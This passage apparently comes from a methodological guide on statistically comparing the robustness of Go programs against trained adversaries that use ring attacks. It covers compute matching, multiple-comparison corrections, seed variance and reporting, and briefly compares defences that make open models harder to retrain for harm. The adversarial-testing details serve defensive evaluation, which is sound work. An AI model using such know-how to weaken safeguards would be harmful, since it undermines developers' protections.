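Two victims with equal visits may use different amounts of computing, because networks can differ in evaluation time, as those by Ju and colleagues do. A comparison at equal visits tests which program judges better after examining the same number of positions, while one at equal time tests which performs better on the same hardware. The developer should choose one as the main comparison and, if possible, run the other as a check.

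Shared memory can also distort a comparison. Game programs often store positions they have already examined in a hash table. Rollason warns that if two versions share one table, the weaker version can benefit from moves the stronger one found. Each program needs its own table, and in an attack test that table should be empty at the start of every game so that stored results don't carry over from one replay to the next.

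Settings other than visits also affect the win rate. When Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against their vision transformer, the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training games than in evaluation games, partly because the victim chose its moves differently in the two. That gap is larger than the ten-point difference this test is designed to detect.

The developer should also decide before the test who wins an unfinished game. Tseng and colleagues' gift adversary learned at one stage to drag games out to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the board as it stood. In training, 59% of games ended this way. The share fell to 22% after the team began counting such games as losses for the adversary, and to zero after it increased the penalty. The developer should also wait for every scheduled game to finish, because stopping at the first 500 results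 would over-represent short games, and win rates may differ between short and long games.

### Many comparisons

Ten victims form 45 possible pairs. If all ten were equally robust, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Testing each opening, colour and visit count separately can also be expected to produce more false alarms, because it adds more comparisons.

Chandrahas's software package offers two standard corrections for multiple comparisons and applies them to every pair of models, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 24 comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/24, the next against 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false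 alarms among the differences it accepts.

When each opening is tested separately, 16 of the ResTNet openings show a significant difference. Thirteen remain significant after Holm's correction and 15 after Benjamini–Hochberg. The comparison of the two overall averages doesn't need this correction if the developer named it as the main comparison in advance. A surprising result in one subgroup is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new openings.

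Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good is another form of multiple comparison, for which a sequential test is the remedy.

### Several training runs for each design

The calculations so far compare two finished programs. Comparing designs requires several training runs of each, because runs that differ only in the random seed can produce networks with different weaknesses.

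There is good evidence from image recognition that this variation can be large. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping once each network passed 99.4% accuracy. They measured certified robustness, the share of 100 test images for which a verification program could prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks. At one size of change, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

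If attack rates in Go varied that much, the difference between two single runs of the same design would have a standard deviation of 41 points, nearly as large as the 46-point gap between 10R and R3(RRT). This comparison may be too pessimistic, because the largest standard deviation in a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, was 11.8 points. The verifier also had a five-minute limit per image, so some of the variation may reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how easy it is to fool. Nobody has measured the variation for ring attacks.

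Choosing the best run doesn't avoid the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on them. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that was robust on one half was robust on the other. For the Mars pictures, it was as low as 0.31, and the most robust network on one half could easily be average on the other. A developer who will release only one network may pick the best of ten, but should measure its attack rate on openings that weren't used to choose it.

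A single run can put two defences in the wrong order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to make an openly available model harder to retrain for harmful uses. Under one attack, RepNoise had the lower (better) harm score with the first seed, 15.7 against 27.5. With two more seeds it scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6. Under another attack, RepNoise again had the lower score only with the first seed, although the averages over three seeds were almost equal. RepNoise's scores varied far more than BECON's, so a developer can't assume that one method's results are stable because another's are.

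Results can vary more between test items than between training runs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which measures how small a change to an image can fool a network, results varied more across images in one run than across five training runs for one image. In that situation, adding test items would help more than adding runs.

Training a board-game program several times is practical at a small scale. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) trains every AlphaZero configuration five times on Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex, and calculates its intervals across runs. Ju and colleagues' 9 by 9 Go networks took about 200 GPU-hours each, so five runs of two designs would take about 2,000. But the ring attack doesn't work on a board that small. Tseng and colleagues recommend a board of at least 13 by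 13 if the full board takes too much compute.

If attack rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, six runs of each design would give a good chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. The number of games need not rise much. If five networks each play one game from each of 99 openings, they play 495 games in total, the same number as one network playing five games from each opening. Using five networks also makes it possible to measure how much the runs differ.

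Attackers also vary between training runs. Tseng and colleagues planned to stop their seventh adversary after 200 million training steps, but its win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. If they had planned to stop slightly earlier, they would have missed this rise and the victim would have looked more robust. Playing five victims of one design against five attackers gives 25 pairings, but their results are not independent because the pairings share models. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses 200 games for each of 25 such pairings of game-playing agents and warns that its intervals may be too narrow for this reason. The analysis should therefore treat the sample as five victims and five attackers.

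### What to publish

Ju and colleagues' table of attack rates by opening made it possible to recalculate their margins of error. The number of visits, which their paper doesn't give, would have made the rates easier to compare with others. A report that others can check and reuse should include:

- the wins and games for each victim from each opening, with the victim's colour, and preferably the game records
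- the openings themselves, the game each came from, the rule for cutting and selecting them, and whether any victim may have trained on them or on similar positions
- the exact network files and program versions, with visits, processor threads, time limits, temperature, scoring rules and any settings that affect passing
- the same details for the attacker, including which network it uses to predict the victim's replies, which victims it trained against and how much computing its training took
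- the random seeds, the number of distinct games, and the treatment of unfinished or excluded games
- the number of training runs for each design, the result of every run, and how the developer chose the checkpoint
- the main comparison and the number of games planned in advance, any early stopping rule, and every other comparison that the developer made
- the standard error and the formula behind it, the number of independent groups, and, for two victims on the same openings, the average difference with its own standard error and the correlation between their rates.
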